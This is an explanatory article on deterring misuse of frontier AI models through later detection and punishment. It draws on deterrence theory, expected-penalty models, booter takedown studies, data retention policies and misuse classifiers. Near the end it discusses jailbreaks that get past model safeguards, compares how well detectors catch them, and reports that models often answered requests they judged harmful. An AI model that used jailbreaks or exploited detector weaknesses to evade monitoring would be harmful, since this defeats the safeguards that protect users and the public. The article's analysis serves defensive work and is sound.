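# Deterring the misuse of frontier AI models by detecting and punishing it afterwards

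## What it means to deter AI misuse after the fact

Deterring AI misuse after the fact means using the threat of a later penalty to discourage people from causing harm with AI models. The penalty can be a closed account, a lawsuit, a prison sentence or, if a state is behind the misuse, retaliation by another state. The threat works only if people considering misuse expect that someone will detect it, trace it to them and respond.

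Developers have reason to care about such threats because their safeguards sometimes fail. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block some of what the training misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the weaknesses of these safeguards in a report on its members' practices. Refusal training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a determined user can sometimes still get an answer. Developers patch the weaknesses they find, but overcorrecting makes a model decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions. Searching for past misuse gives developers another chance to catch it. They can find patterns in usage logs that real-time screening missed, though keeping the logs reduces users' privacy somewhat. The Forum's listed responses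 range from ending a session to human review and, in severe cases, involving law enforcement.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How its developer releases it largely determines whether anyone can examine its use afterwards. Users reach a *hosted model* only through the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, which can record what they do and cut off their access. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model themselves, so the developer largely cannot record its use or ban users.

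*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model by a person, group or state to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use a very similar definition, which excludes accidents and incompetence, and they acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as harmful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, add the condition that the use must go against the developer's intent. This condition makes no difference for a fraudster on a commercial service, but it matters when a government commissions a surveillance system to persecute a minority. The developer and the government then want the same thing, so the developer will not punish anybody, and only the wider definition, without the condition, counts the use as misuse.

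A *misuser* is anyone who misuses a model or is deciding whether to, and a *defender* is the developer, police force or government that threatens a response. *Post-hoc detection* means finding misuse after the model has answered, from records, reports or damage. The *response* is whatever the defender then does about it.

### Denial and punishment

The standard vocabulary for such threats comes from the Cold War. Glenn Snyder, an American scholar of military strategy, saw deterrence as the power to dissuade another party from acting against one's interests, and argued that this power need not rest on a threat of punishment. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, dates the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to a 1960 article of Snyder's, but Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold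 War*, cites a Princeton monograph from January 1959 with both terms in its title. Snyder developed the framework at book length in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

*Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or too laborious. Snyder's example was an army strong enough to stop an invader from taking ground. *Deterrence by punishment* leaves the act possible but attaches a penalty to it, which in Snyder's setting meant nuclear retaliation. According to Schaub (2009), a denial threat reduces what an adversary stands to gain from defiance, while a punishment threat increases what it stands to lose.

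A locked car with nothing valuable on the seats deters theft by denial. Swan uses this example in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* and adds that thieves become more likely to turn to easier targets. Switching to another tool or target instead of giving up is called *displacement*, and a threat of punishment can also lead to it. Acker's example of deterrence by punishment, in *Deterrence*, is the parking meter. Most motorists pay because of what may happen if they do not, although nothing prevents them from parking for free. In AI, a classifier that blocks requests for help with malware deters by denial if would-be attackers come to see the attempt as a waste of time. The prospect of prosecution for generating sexual images of children deters by punishment, even where a model exists that would produce them.

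Snyder himself warned that "an absolutely sharp distinction between the punishment and denial functions cannot be made". Swan's list of protections for the car includes cameras, which do little to stop a theft in progress. Much of their effect comes from the thief's fear of being identified. An account ban also combines punishment and denial, since it takes something away from the misuser and makes the next attempt harder.

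Rushby reports that Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman consider denial more reliable than punishment, though he also cites critics who call denial vague and possibly unworkable against newer forms of aggression. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) gives reasons for favouring denial that apply fairly directly to AI. Denial, unlike punishment, does not require the defender to know who was responsible. It can also still help when deterrence fails, because a filter can block a request from someone it did not discourage from trying, whereas a failed threat of punishment does not prevent the harm. But these arguments assume that the defence holds. Once a misuser has found a way past a model's safeguards, only the threat of punishment can still deter them.

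### Stopping the offender and repairing the safeguard

Suppose a developer discovers that a user has been getting a model's help with fraud, closes the account, and retrains the classifier that missed the requests. Closing the account stops the fraudster from using the model, at least for a while, and retraining the classifier makes the same trick less likely to work for anyone else. Both measures help even if the threat of a ban deters no one.

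Snyder wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence works on the enemy's capability to do damage. Schelling similarly argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a country with enough force can disarm, confine or shut out an opponent without appealing to what the opponent wants. Closing an account is mostly defence in this sense, and so is monitoring, which Shah and colleagues define as detecting attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and responding so that the attempts cannot lead to severe harm.

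Repair does not require a penalty. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them a model had written them. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments now has tests to tell humans from machines, which work whether or not anyone punishes the next sender.

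Deterrence occurs only when someone who would otherwise have misused a model refrains because of the response they expect. That person can be the offender or an onlooker. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) distinguishes the effect of anticipating a punishment from the effect of having undergone one, which may change an offender's estimate of the risk next time. For onlookers, as Acker puts it, the punishment of a known offender serves as an example. A ban that the developer never publicises gives them no example. If it also fails to discourage the banned user, it has deterred nobody, although it has stopped one course of misuse and may have exposed a hole in the safeguards.

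The number of bans is a poor measure of deterrence. A threat that deterred all misuse would produce no bans, and a rising count may reflect better detection, more misuse or both.

### The misuse chain and the case for acting late

Anderljung and Hazell place responses at the end of the Misuse Chain, in which a misuser obtains the capabilities they need, uses them to cause harm, and then faces any consequences. Defenders can intervene at each stage. To reduce sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), a developer can block an image model from producing sexual content, a social media platform can find the images and stop their spread, and a court can punish the person who made them. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell write that the final stage aims to deter future attempts or rectify the harm already done.

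Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at the later stages where that is enough, to limit the burden on legitimate users. Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The tradeoff tends to be worse for early measures because they rely on less information. A question about the most effective ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from a security professional testing an employer's defences, and the developer often cannot tell which. An investigator who arrives later can see what else the user asked for and how the answers were used. They give this as part of the reason why law enforcement mostly finds and punishes crimes and does less to preempt them.

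The paper turns the trade-off into a product of two ratios:

- **Value ratio:** (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)
- **Targetedness ratio:** (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those legitimate uses)

Multiplied out, this is the harm that a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness has the fraction the other way up; the equation is the version that fits the argument.)

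In an invented example, a model receives a million legitimate requests worth 1 unit each and 100 misuses that each do 1,000 units of harm, so the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuses and 10% of the legitimate requests has a targetedness of 9. The product is 0.9, so the filter destroys slightly more value than it saves. A review of past records that catches only half of the misuses but wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would have a targetedness of 500 and a product of 50, if catching a misuse afterwards were as effective as blocking it.

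The harm has usually happened by the time of the review, so a late response can usually prevent only further misuse, by the same person or by others who learn of the response. If the response averts future harm equal to a tenth of each misuse it catches, the product falls to 5, and if it averts nothing, the product falls to zero. Mistakes can also do more damage at this stage, since a wrongly banned user loses the whole service rather than the one answer lost to a wrong refusal. Precision alone therefore doesn't justify acting late, because the response must also stop or deter someone.

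Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities where the possible harm is very large, where later measures do too little, or where a restriction barely affects legitimate users. Some early measures mainly support later ones. For example, a log of what a hosted model produced, and for whom, does not block misuse by itself, but it can help the police find a perpetrator.

### Who threatens whom

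A threat of punishment can operate in three relations, and the defender's means differ a good deal between them.

A developer can threaten to punish its own users for misuse. It can act quickly because it holds the usage records and can close an account without going to court. But it can do little more on its own authority than take away access to its service. For heavier penalties, it has to sue or involve the police.

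Governments can threaten misusers with heavier penalties. Anderljung and Hazell cite American law on unauthorised access to computer networks, which carries sentences of up to ten years, and recent laws in several jurisdictions against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Criminal law can also punish failed attempts, just as prosecutors can charge an incompetent assassin with attempted murder. If the misuser is another state, a government can rarely put the culprit on trial and has to consider sanctions or other retaliation. Anderljung and Hazell think this weak position partly explains the American export controls on AI chips for China, because a government that sees little chance of intervening later restricts access early.

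Governments can also threaten developers with penalties for carelessness about other people's misuse. American credit card law is a precedent. It lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. AI law can be much looser. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act addresses misuse only indirectly once a system is in use. The Act restricts certain manipulative or exploitative uses and requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to take measures to use them as instructed, but these deployers need not anticipate new malicious applications of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The duty to follow instructions falls on deployers, who often did not build the underlying model.

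### Detect, attribute, respond, be believed

For the threat to work in each of these relations, the defender has to detect the misuse, attribute it to those responsible, penalize them, and convince potential misusers beforehand that it will do so. Failure at any of these steps can make the threat empty, and doubt about any of them reduces the penalty that a misuser has reason to expect.

Detection matters most where denial is unlikely to work. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that anyone can already run small, inexpensive models that produce on-message political content, and concludes that policy should shift from controlling access towards detection and attribution. It recommends looking for suspicious behaviour in online conversations, whichever model wrote the text. The platform hosting those conversations is better placed than the model's developer to notice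 such behaviour. But detection and attribution deter misuse only if a response follows.

*Attribution* means establishing which person, group or state is responsible for an act. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tools that trace where models and their outputs came from, which can help investigators after an incident and support accountability. How much attribution a defender needs depends on the response. A developer can close an account without knowing who owns it, but a prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a government that wants to retaliate against a state needs to know which state was responsible.

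Responses to misuse range from a warning to a prison term, and different defenders can impose different ones. A developer that detects a serious crime and knows the culprit may still be unable to threaten more than a ban unless the police take up the case.

Belief, the last item in the list, has to exist before the misuser acts. A threat's *credibility* is the degree to which the threatened party thinks the defender would carry it out. Tyler describes research on whether people who think they are more likely to be caught and punished commit fewer crimes. The relevant measure is the person's own estimate of the risk, which may be well above or below the true rate. A developer gets little deterrence from excellent detection if nobody has heard of it, while a reputation for catching and punishing misusers may deter more people than the developer's actual detection would justify.

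Building that belief is difficult. Zilincik and Sweijs observe that a defender can show its means of denial in exercises and demonstrations, but that its willingness to punish after the fact is harder to convey. The need for secrecy makes it harder still. Anderljung and Hazell point out that speed cameras lose much of their effect once drivers know where the cameras are, and that tax authorities keep quiet about exactly how they find fraud. A developer likewise has to convince misusers that it catches people without explaining how.

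## How the expected penalty changes a misuser's choice

The expected penalty needed to deter a misuser depends on what they would gain from the misuse. The standard way to weigh the two comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources for something else. On this account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose from a crime, and need not have unusual motives.

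### Becker's condition

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offence brings in (money plus any satisfaction), f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the person puts on each outcome. A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average result, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $100. For such a person the expression reduces to Y − p × f, and they refrain when p × f is greater than G, the amount by which Y exceeds the value of their best alternative.

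For AI misuse, it helps to split the probability of punishment into the steps that a defender has to complete. A risk-neutral misuser then refrains when

d × a × r × L > G

In this version, d is the chance that someone detects the misuse, a is the chance that the defender attributes detected misuse to the right person, r is the chance that punishment follows attribution, and L is the loss from the punishment. The left-hand side is the *expected penalty*, the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. That probability is the product of d, a and r because each step can succeed only if the one before it did.

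L includes everything the misuser loses through punishment. Becker valued a prison term as the discounted value of the earnings the prisoner forgoes, plus the amount the prisoner would pay to avoid prison's restrictions. L also includes confiscated profits, because the condition counts the gain G in full even if the misuser is caught. G can include revenge or political effect, which are hard to value in money, and it is smaller when lawful work pays better.

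An account ban does not depend on attribution, so its expected penalty is d × r × L, with different values of r and L than for a prosecution. A risk-neutral misuser who faces both a ban and prosecution adds the two expected penalties.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster would make $20,000 more by having a hosted model write scam messages than by spending the time any other way. Prosecution would cost the fraudster $200,000. The chance of detection is 0.5, the chance of attribution after detection is 0.4, and the chance of punishment after attribution is 0.3.

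| Case | d | a | r | Delay | Expected penalty | Above the $20,000 gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | none | $12,000 | No |
| Punishment twice as likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | none | $24,000 | Yes |
| The same, two years later | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 years | $11,760 | No |
| Certain punishment, two years later | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2 years | $19,600 | No |

With the starting values, the fraudster has a 6% chance of punishment, even though the developer detects half of all misuse. Deterrence requires a chance above 10%, which is the gain divided by the loss. Doubling any one of the four factors on the left would deter the fraudster. An improvement of ten percentage points adds the most to the expected penalty when it is made to the lowest probability. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 adds $4,000, while raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only $2,400.

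The last two rows assume that the fraudster values a loss one year away at 0.7 of the same loss today, so a loss two years away counts for 0.49. A two-year delay therefore cancels the effect of doubling r, and a delay of about six months would be enough to stop the penalty from deterring. With a two-year delay, the penalty would fall slightly short of deterring even if every fraudster whom investigators identify were certain to be punished. The defender would have to act faster, detect or identify more offenders, or impose a larger loss. The result depends heavily on how impatient the fraudster is. For one who discounts future losses by only 5% a year, the penalty in the third row would be worth $21,660 and would still deter.

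### Beliefs, attitudes to risk and offenders with little to lose

The misuser's choice depends on their own estimates of d, a and r. If the fraudster believed the chance of detection was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected penalty in the second row would fall from $24,000 to $4,800. Becker's approach can allow for such errors, since he denied that it assumed perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation.

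The criminologist Daniel Nagin wrote in a 2013 review that novices and people who have never offended think punishment more likely than experienced offenders do, and that people adjust their estimates of the risk according to whether they avoid arrest (quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space, 2022). If AI misusers learn in the same way, a developer that watches an account for months before acting gives the account's owner reason to think that the misuse has gone unnoticed.

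Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of the economic literature, relays a more hopeful argument. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so when they think detection is very unlikely, even a small rise in the perceived chance could change their behaviour considerably. This would be a reason to publicise a handful of arrests in a field where most misusers expect none, though the argument is inferred from how people judge probabilities, not from measurements of publicity's effect.

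How strongly a penalty deters also depends on the misuser's attitude to risk. A 12% chance of losing $200,000 and a 6% chance of losing $400,000 have the same expected penalty of $24,000. Both deter a risk-neutral misuser equally, but the rarer, heavier penalty deters a risk-averse misuser more and a risk-preferring one less. Becker proved that, in general, raising the probability of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage if and only if the offender prefers risk. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that probability had the larger effect, so he concluded that offenders there preferred risk, at least at the punishments then in force.

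L can also vary a good deal between people who face the same sentence. Becker pointed out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being sent there. According to Mapping Ignorance, repeat offenders lose less from a further conviction because they have already suffered the informal consequences of being labelled a criminal. If the fraudster in the example stood to lose $50,000 instead of $200,000, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 40% to deter them. If the loss were smaller than the $20,000 gain, even certain punishment would not deter them. This may well be the case when the only punishment is a ban and the person profits from a model and can find a substitute.

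### Certainty, severity and speed

In Becker's condition, certainty and severity are interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender. This makes severity tempting, because a legislature can lengthen a sentence with a vote, while better detection needs staff and equipment. Becker concluded that if offenders were risk-neutral, society would lose least by letting the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and raising the punishment to compensate. He thought the saving on police and courts might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but convicted rarely. He also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, in which case raising L lowers r.

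Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of the probability and severity of punishment constant and ask which combination serves society best, given that police work and imprisonment both cost money. The answer depends on how offenders respond, and research on ordinary crime suggests that severity matters far less than the simple condition implies.

Nagin's 2013 review concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, drew on the review for *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The agency says that even very harsh punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Prison keeps offenders off the street, but the agency thinks prison sentences are unlikely to deter future crime. Police deter crime when they make people think offenders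 are more likely to be caught.

In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed economic studies, mainly from the previous twenty years, and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful work, but far less that it responds to harsher sanctions. The finding about work fits Becker's account, in which a better alternative lowers G. The finding about police is harder to interpret. A patrol can deter a burglar with the prospect of arrest or by standing in the way, so some of the effect may be denial.

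Impatience could explain part of the weak response to severity, even if offenders don't like risk. For someone with the fraudster's discount factor of 0.7, doubling a prison term from five years to ten increases the loss by only about 17%, because the added years are so far in the future. By contrast, doubling the chance of serving the original term doubles the expected penalty.

The speed of punishment has received less attention in these reviews. Tyler ranks it second in importance, after the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its size. He adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, have a significant effect on how frequently they break rules. If the ranking holds for AI misuse, a modest penalty within days could deter better than a heavier one after a long prosecution. A developer can ban a user quickly, but a ban may be too small a loss to deter many misusers.

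Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, narrows the conventional principle that the certainty of punishment deters crime to a claim about the certainty of *apprehension*. If so, the example overstates what a defender gains by doubling r, and better detection and attribution would deter more. This is difficult to apply to AI, however, because apprehension normally means an encounter with the police, which most people would want to avoid even if no sentence followed. When a developer finds a suspicious conversation in its records, the user suffers nothing, and may not even know, until somebody acts on it.

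### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

Cybercrime is a closer comparison than burglary. One of its better-measured forms is the trade in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called *booters* sell these attacks. According to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and customers need little technical skill. Typical uses include disrupting school exams and knocking opponents out of online games. Many customers wrongly believe that using booters is legal. Because police believe that the users are largely minors, they have mostly pursued the operators, so an ordinary customer's chance of prosecution has been low.

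In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied how the number of attacks changed after police action. Their data came from a network of decoy machines that had recorded the victims of a common type of attack since 2014, and from the running totals that booters display on their websites, which the researchers had collected weekly since November 2017. They fitted a statistical model to the decoy data from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. Five such periods matched known events.

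| Event | Date | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

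The largest fall in the table, around the time of the Mirai sentencing, is not the most reliable result because other events were disturbing the market then. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and they give more weight to the broad disruptions of October 2016 and December 2018. But those disruptions also denied people access by making working booters harder to find, in addition to any fear of punishment they caused.

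Another weakness of the method is that the researchers started from dips in the data and then matched them to events, so an event that changed nothing could not appear in the table, and some matches may be coincidental. They acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused the falls. Differences between countries lend some support to their interpretation. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, a difference they link to Russia's attitude to extradition. In the Netherlands, attacks more than doubled, and Collier and colleagues suspect reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

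In December 2016, police in more than a dozen countries also acted against booter users, arresting 34 people and interviewing and cautioning 101 suspects. The data don't show the separate effect of this action because it came less than six weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, when attacks were already well below trend. Otherwise, it might have been the most useful case for judging how users respond to penalties.

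The most suggestive result came from an advertising campaign that punished nobody. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google search adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that DoS attacks were illegal. Attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States during 2017. While the adverts ran, growth stopped almost completely in Britain but sped up somewhat in the United States. British growth resumed after the campaign. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds, but add that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects.

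Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a belief, widespread among booter users, that the attacks did little harm and were effectively legal. They do not regard this as classical deterrence, in which offenders recalculate their risk. The campaign seems to have kept new users out and may have had no effect on existing ones. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because someone who learns that an act is a crime may come to think it wrong but also has a new reason to expect punishment. Researchers cannot tell from attack counts which of these changed the person's mind.

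Results from other online markets are less encouraging. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard suggesting that dark web drug markets earned more after high-profile sentences. They also cite a study of a large police operation against such markets. The operation reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no visible long-term effect on trade.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) also examined the FBI's December 2018 operation, using traffic data from internet providers and exchange points. It found that many alternative booters remained after the seizures. It estimated a smaller fall in attacks than Collier and colleagues did, and they suggest that this may be because it covered only four months and so could not account for seasonal changes.

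### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The police tried again on a larger scale four years later, and Vu and colleagues could follow the results more closely. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old operator. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 more domains. Between the waves, the NCA revealed that some of the booters still available were fakes it had set up. These sites let people register and then warned them about the law, and officers visited a small number of those people in person.

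Vu and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the page that visitors to a seized domain saw, so they could count the visits. They combined these counts with two datasets from decoys, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, the booters' own totals, and messages from HackForums and Telegram.

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the new domains closely resembled the old ones, but the sites that returned after the first wave got 80–90% less traffic than the originals.

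Attacks recovered faster than the websites did. The first wave of takedowns cut global attack volume by 20–40%, depending on the dataset, for about six weeks at most. The drop was statistically significant only for the type of attack most associated with booters. Vu and colleagues treat the 20–40% as an upper bound because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of their four datasets also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no clear effect on volume. They say the market recovered about as quickly as it did in 2018, although Collier and colleagues had estimated ten weeks for the 2018 operation.

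If fear of punishment had made most customers give up, attacks should have stayed low along with visits to the returning sites, but they did not. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have replaced the old ones, or that customers may have switched to other services and methods. Two large booters, which together accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of takedowns.

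Some people who wrote about booters did change their attitudes. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than researchers had found five years earlier, when members mostly dismissed the skill of the British police. But there were few relevant posts, and the forum no longer seems to be a major source of customers. Some operators also became more cautious. The day after the first seizures, one wrote on Telegram that the business was risky and unsustainable, and 23 of the 48 booters in that wave never returned. But a market can lose many of its sellers and keep most of its customers, especially if the large sellers remain.

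An earlier intervention suggests that inconvenience can discourage customers without the threat of arrest. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. For casual customers, a less convenient way to pay may be enough to make an attack not worth buying. In Becker's terms, the inconvenience lowers G but doesn't change the expected penalty.

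*Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post by the Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says that the police probably cannot eliminate booters, but that it would be a win if booters went from being a casual tool for teenagers and gamers to a niche service for committed criminals.

### Warnings on hacked computers

Studies of police action have to infer deterrence from what happens in a whole market, where many things change at once. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) instead reports two experiments on computers set up solely for intruders to break into. Some computers displayed a warning once an intruder had entered, and others did not. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

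The warning significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*, in which offenders limit what they do to reduce their risk but do not give up. The warning had less effect on the length of repeated intrusions on computers with high bandwidth. This may be because such machines are more useful to an intruder, which makes G higher, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

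According to START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Maimon expected the results to hold for most computers but not for the networks of governments and financial institutions, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

### Applying the results to AI services

The finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity probably applies to AI misuse too, since there is no obvious reason why people who misuse a model should pay closer attention to the length of a sentence than burglars do. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because most of the evidence comes from places where police can arrest the people they identify. A misuser may be in a country that will not investigate, in which case better detection by the developer raises d while r stays close to zero.

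The booter studies are more relevant to casual misusers than to professionals. A teenager who uses an image model to make a sexual picture of a classmate may be as ignorant of the law as the typical booter customer, so a warning could deter them. Developers of hosted models can also aim warnings more precisely than the NCA could, because they see the request itself, while the NCA had to guess from a search term. The British results suggest that such warnings work mainly on newcomers and need to continue for as long as new people arrive. They give little reason to expect warnings to deter an organised fraud group, which already knows that fraud is illegal.

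Takedowns are a poorer comparison for a developer's bans, because a takedown forces all of a criminal seller's customers to look elsewhere, while a ban removes one user and leaves the service running for everyone else. They are more like police action against a criminal business that sells access to a model for harmful purposes. The rapid return of the booters suggests that the effect of such action could be short-lived, particularly since customers may also be able to turn to a model that nobody monitors.

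A warning banner might be more believable to a user of a hosted model than to an intruder on a hacked computer. The intruder has reason to think that the owner does not know who they are, whereas the user has an account, perhaps with a payment card attached. However, ending a conversation early may not limit the damage as ending an intrusion early does, because a misuser who needs one piece of working code may have it before any warning appears.

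None of these studies measured the misuse of AI, so a developer cannot use their percentages in its own calculation. A developer could run a more direct test, similar to Maimon's experiments, by showing a warning about detection and prosecution to a random half of the users whose requests looked suspicious, leaving its filters unchanged, and comparing what the two groups did afterwards. The comparison would still be incomplete, because users who stopped making suspicious requests might have given up, become more careful or moved to another model. Researchers studying booters partly solved this problem by using decoy machines, which recorded many attacks regardless of which service had launched them. The equivalent for AI misuse would be a count of the harm itself, such as reports of fraud or intrusions, with some way of telling how much of it involved a model.

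## Finding misuse in the records afterwards

A developer looking for past misuse can search only the records it has kept, and it often deletes the text of business customers' requests within a month.

### What developers keep

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and, if they pay, payment details. It also collects their requests and the model's answers. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, keeps *abuse monitoring logs* for its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. These logs can contain requests, answers and the results of classifiers run on them.

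How long Anthropic keeps a conversation depends on the product and on whether its automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the periods for consumers, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists those for businesses.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
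| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in the abuse monitoring logs | Where the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people |

Retention periods matter for slow investigations. If a company discovers a break-in after two months and traces it to an API account that no classifier flagged, the AI developer may have already deleted the account's records. A seven-year-old classifier score can show that a user was flagged, but not what the user asked for.

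Some business customers leave even fewer records. Under a *zero data retention* contract, OpenAI keeps their requests and answers out of its abuse logs and makes the customers responsible for their own users' conduct. It still keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse for staff to review, because the law requires it to report them.

### Classifiers that read the record

Staff can't read every conversation because there are too many, so developers run classifiers on them first. A classifier that runs after the model has answered can take longer than a real-time filter, because no user is waiting, and it can use the whole conversation.

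*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared eleven detectors on a test called BELLS. Five were specialised products for screening requests. The other six were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, which the researchers asked whether a request was harmful. The test had 990 plainly worded requests, which were harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 *jailbreaks*, which are requests rewritten to get past a model's safeguards.

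| Detector | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 90% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 80% | 0.0% |

(The paper's main results table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns the wrong way round. The figures above follow its breakdown by type of harm, which matches the opposite order.)

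LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plain requests for harmful help. Mariaccia and colleagues think such products have been trained to detect the patterns of known jailbreaks rather than harm itself. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, runs on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model.

The researchers also found that models often answered requests that they correctly classed as harmful when asked to judge them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with up to 30% of these requests and Mistral Large with more than half. This supports checking the record afterwards, since even the model that gave a harmful answer may be able to identify the request as harmful on a second reading.

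BELLS is weak evidence of what developers can detect today. It tested single text messages without the answers to them, on models that developers have since replaced. Mariaccia and colleagues also had no access to the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic use internally.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misusers are rare. In an invented example, a developer has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to misusers. Its classifier flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 900 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers.

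With GPT-4's rates from BELLS, the same developer would flag about 870 misusers and 150,000 other people, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Those rates are also per request, and an account may send hundreds. If each harmless request had an independent 1.5% chance of being flagged, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 78% chance of at least one flag. A developer therefore cannot treat one flagged request as proof that an account is misusing its model.

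The provider can narrow the list by having people review the flagged accounts or by looking for a second piece of evidence, such as a link to an account it has already banned. The last two rows below show each method used alone. For human review, the assumption is that reviewers confirm 90% of flagged misusers and wrongly confirm 5% of other flagged users. For the second piece of evidence, the assumption is that 50% of flagged misusers and 1% of other flagged users have a link to a banned account.

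| Accounts | Misusers | Other users | Misusers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
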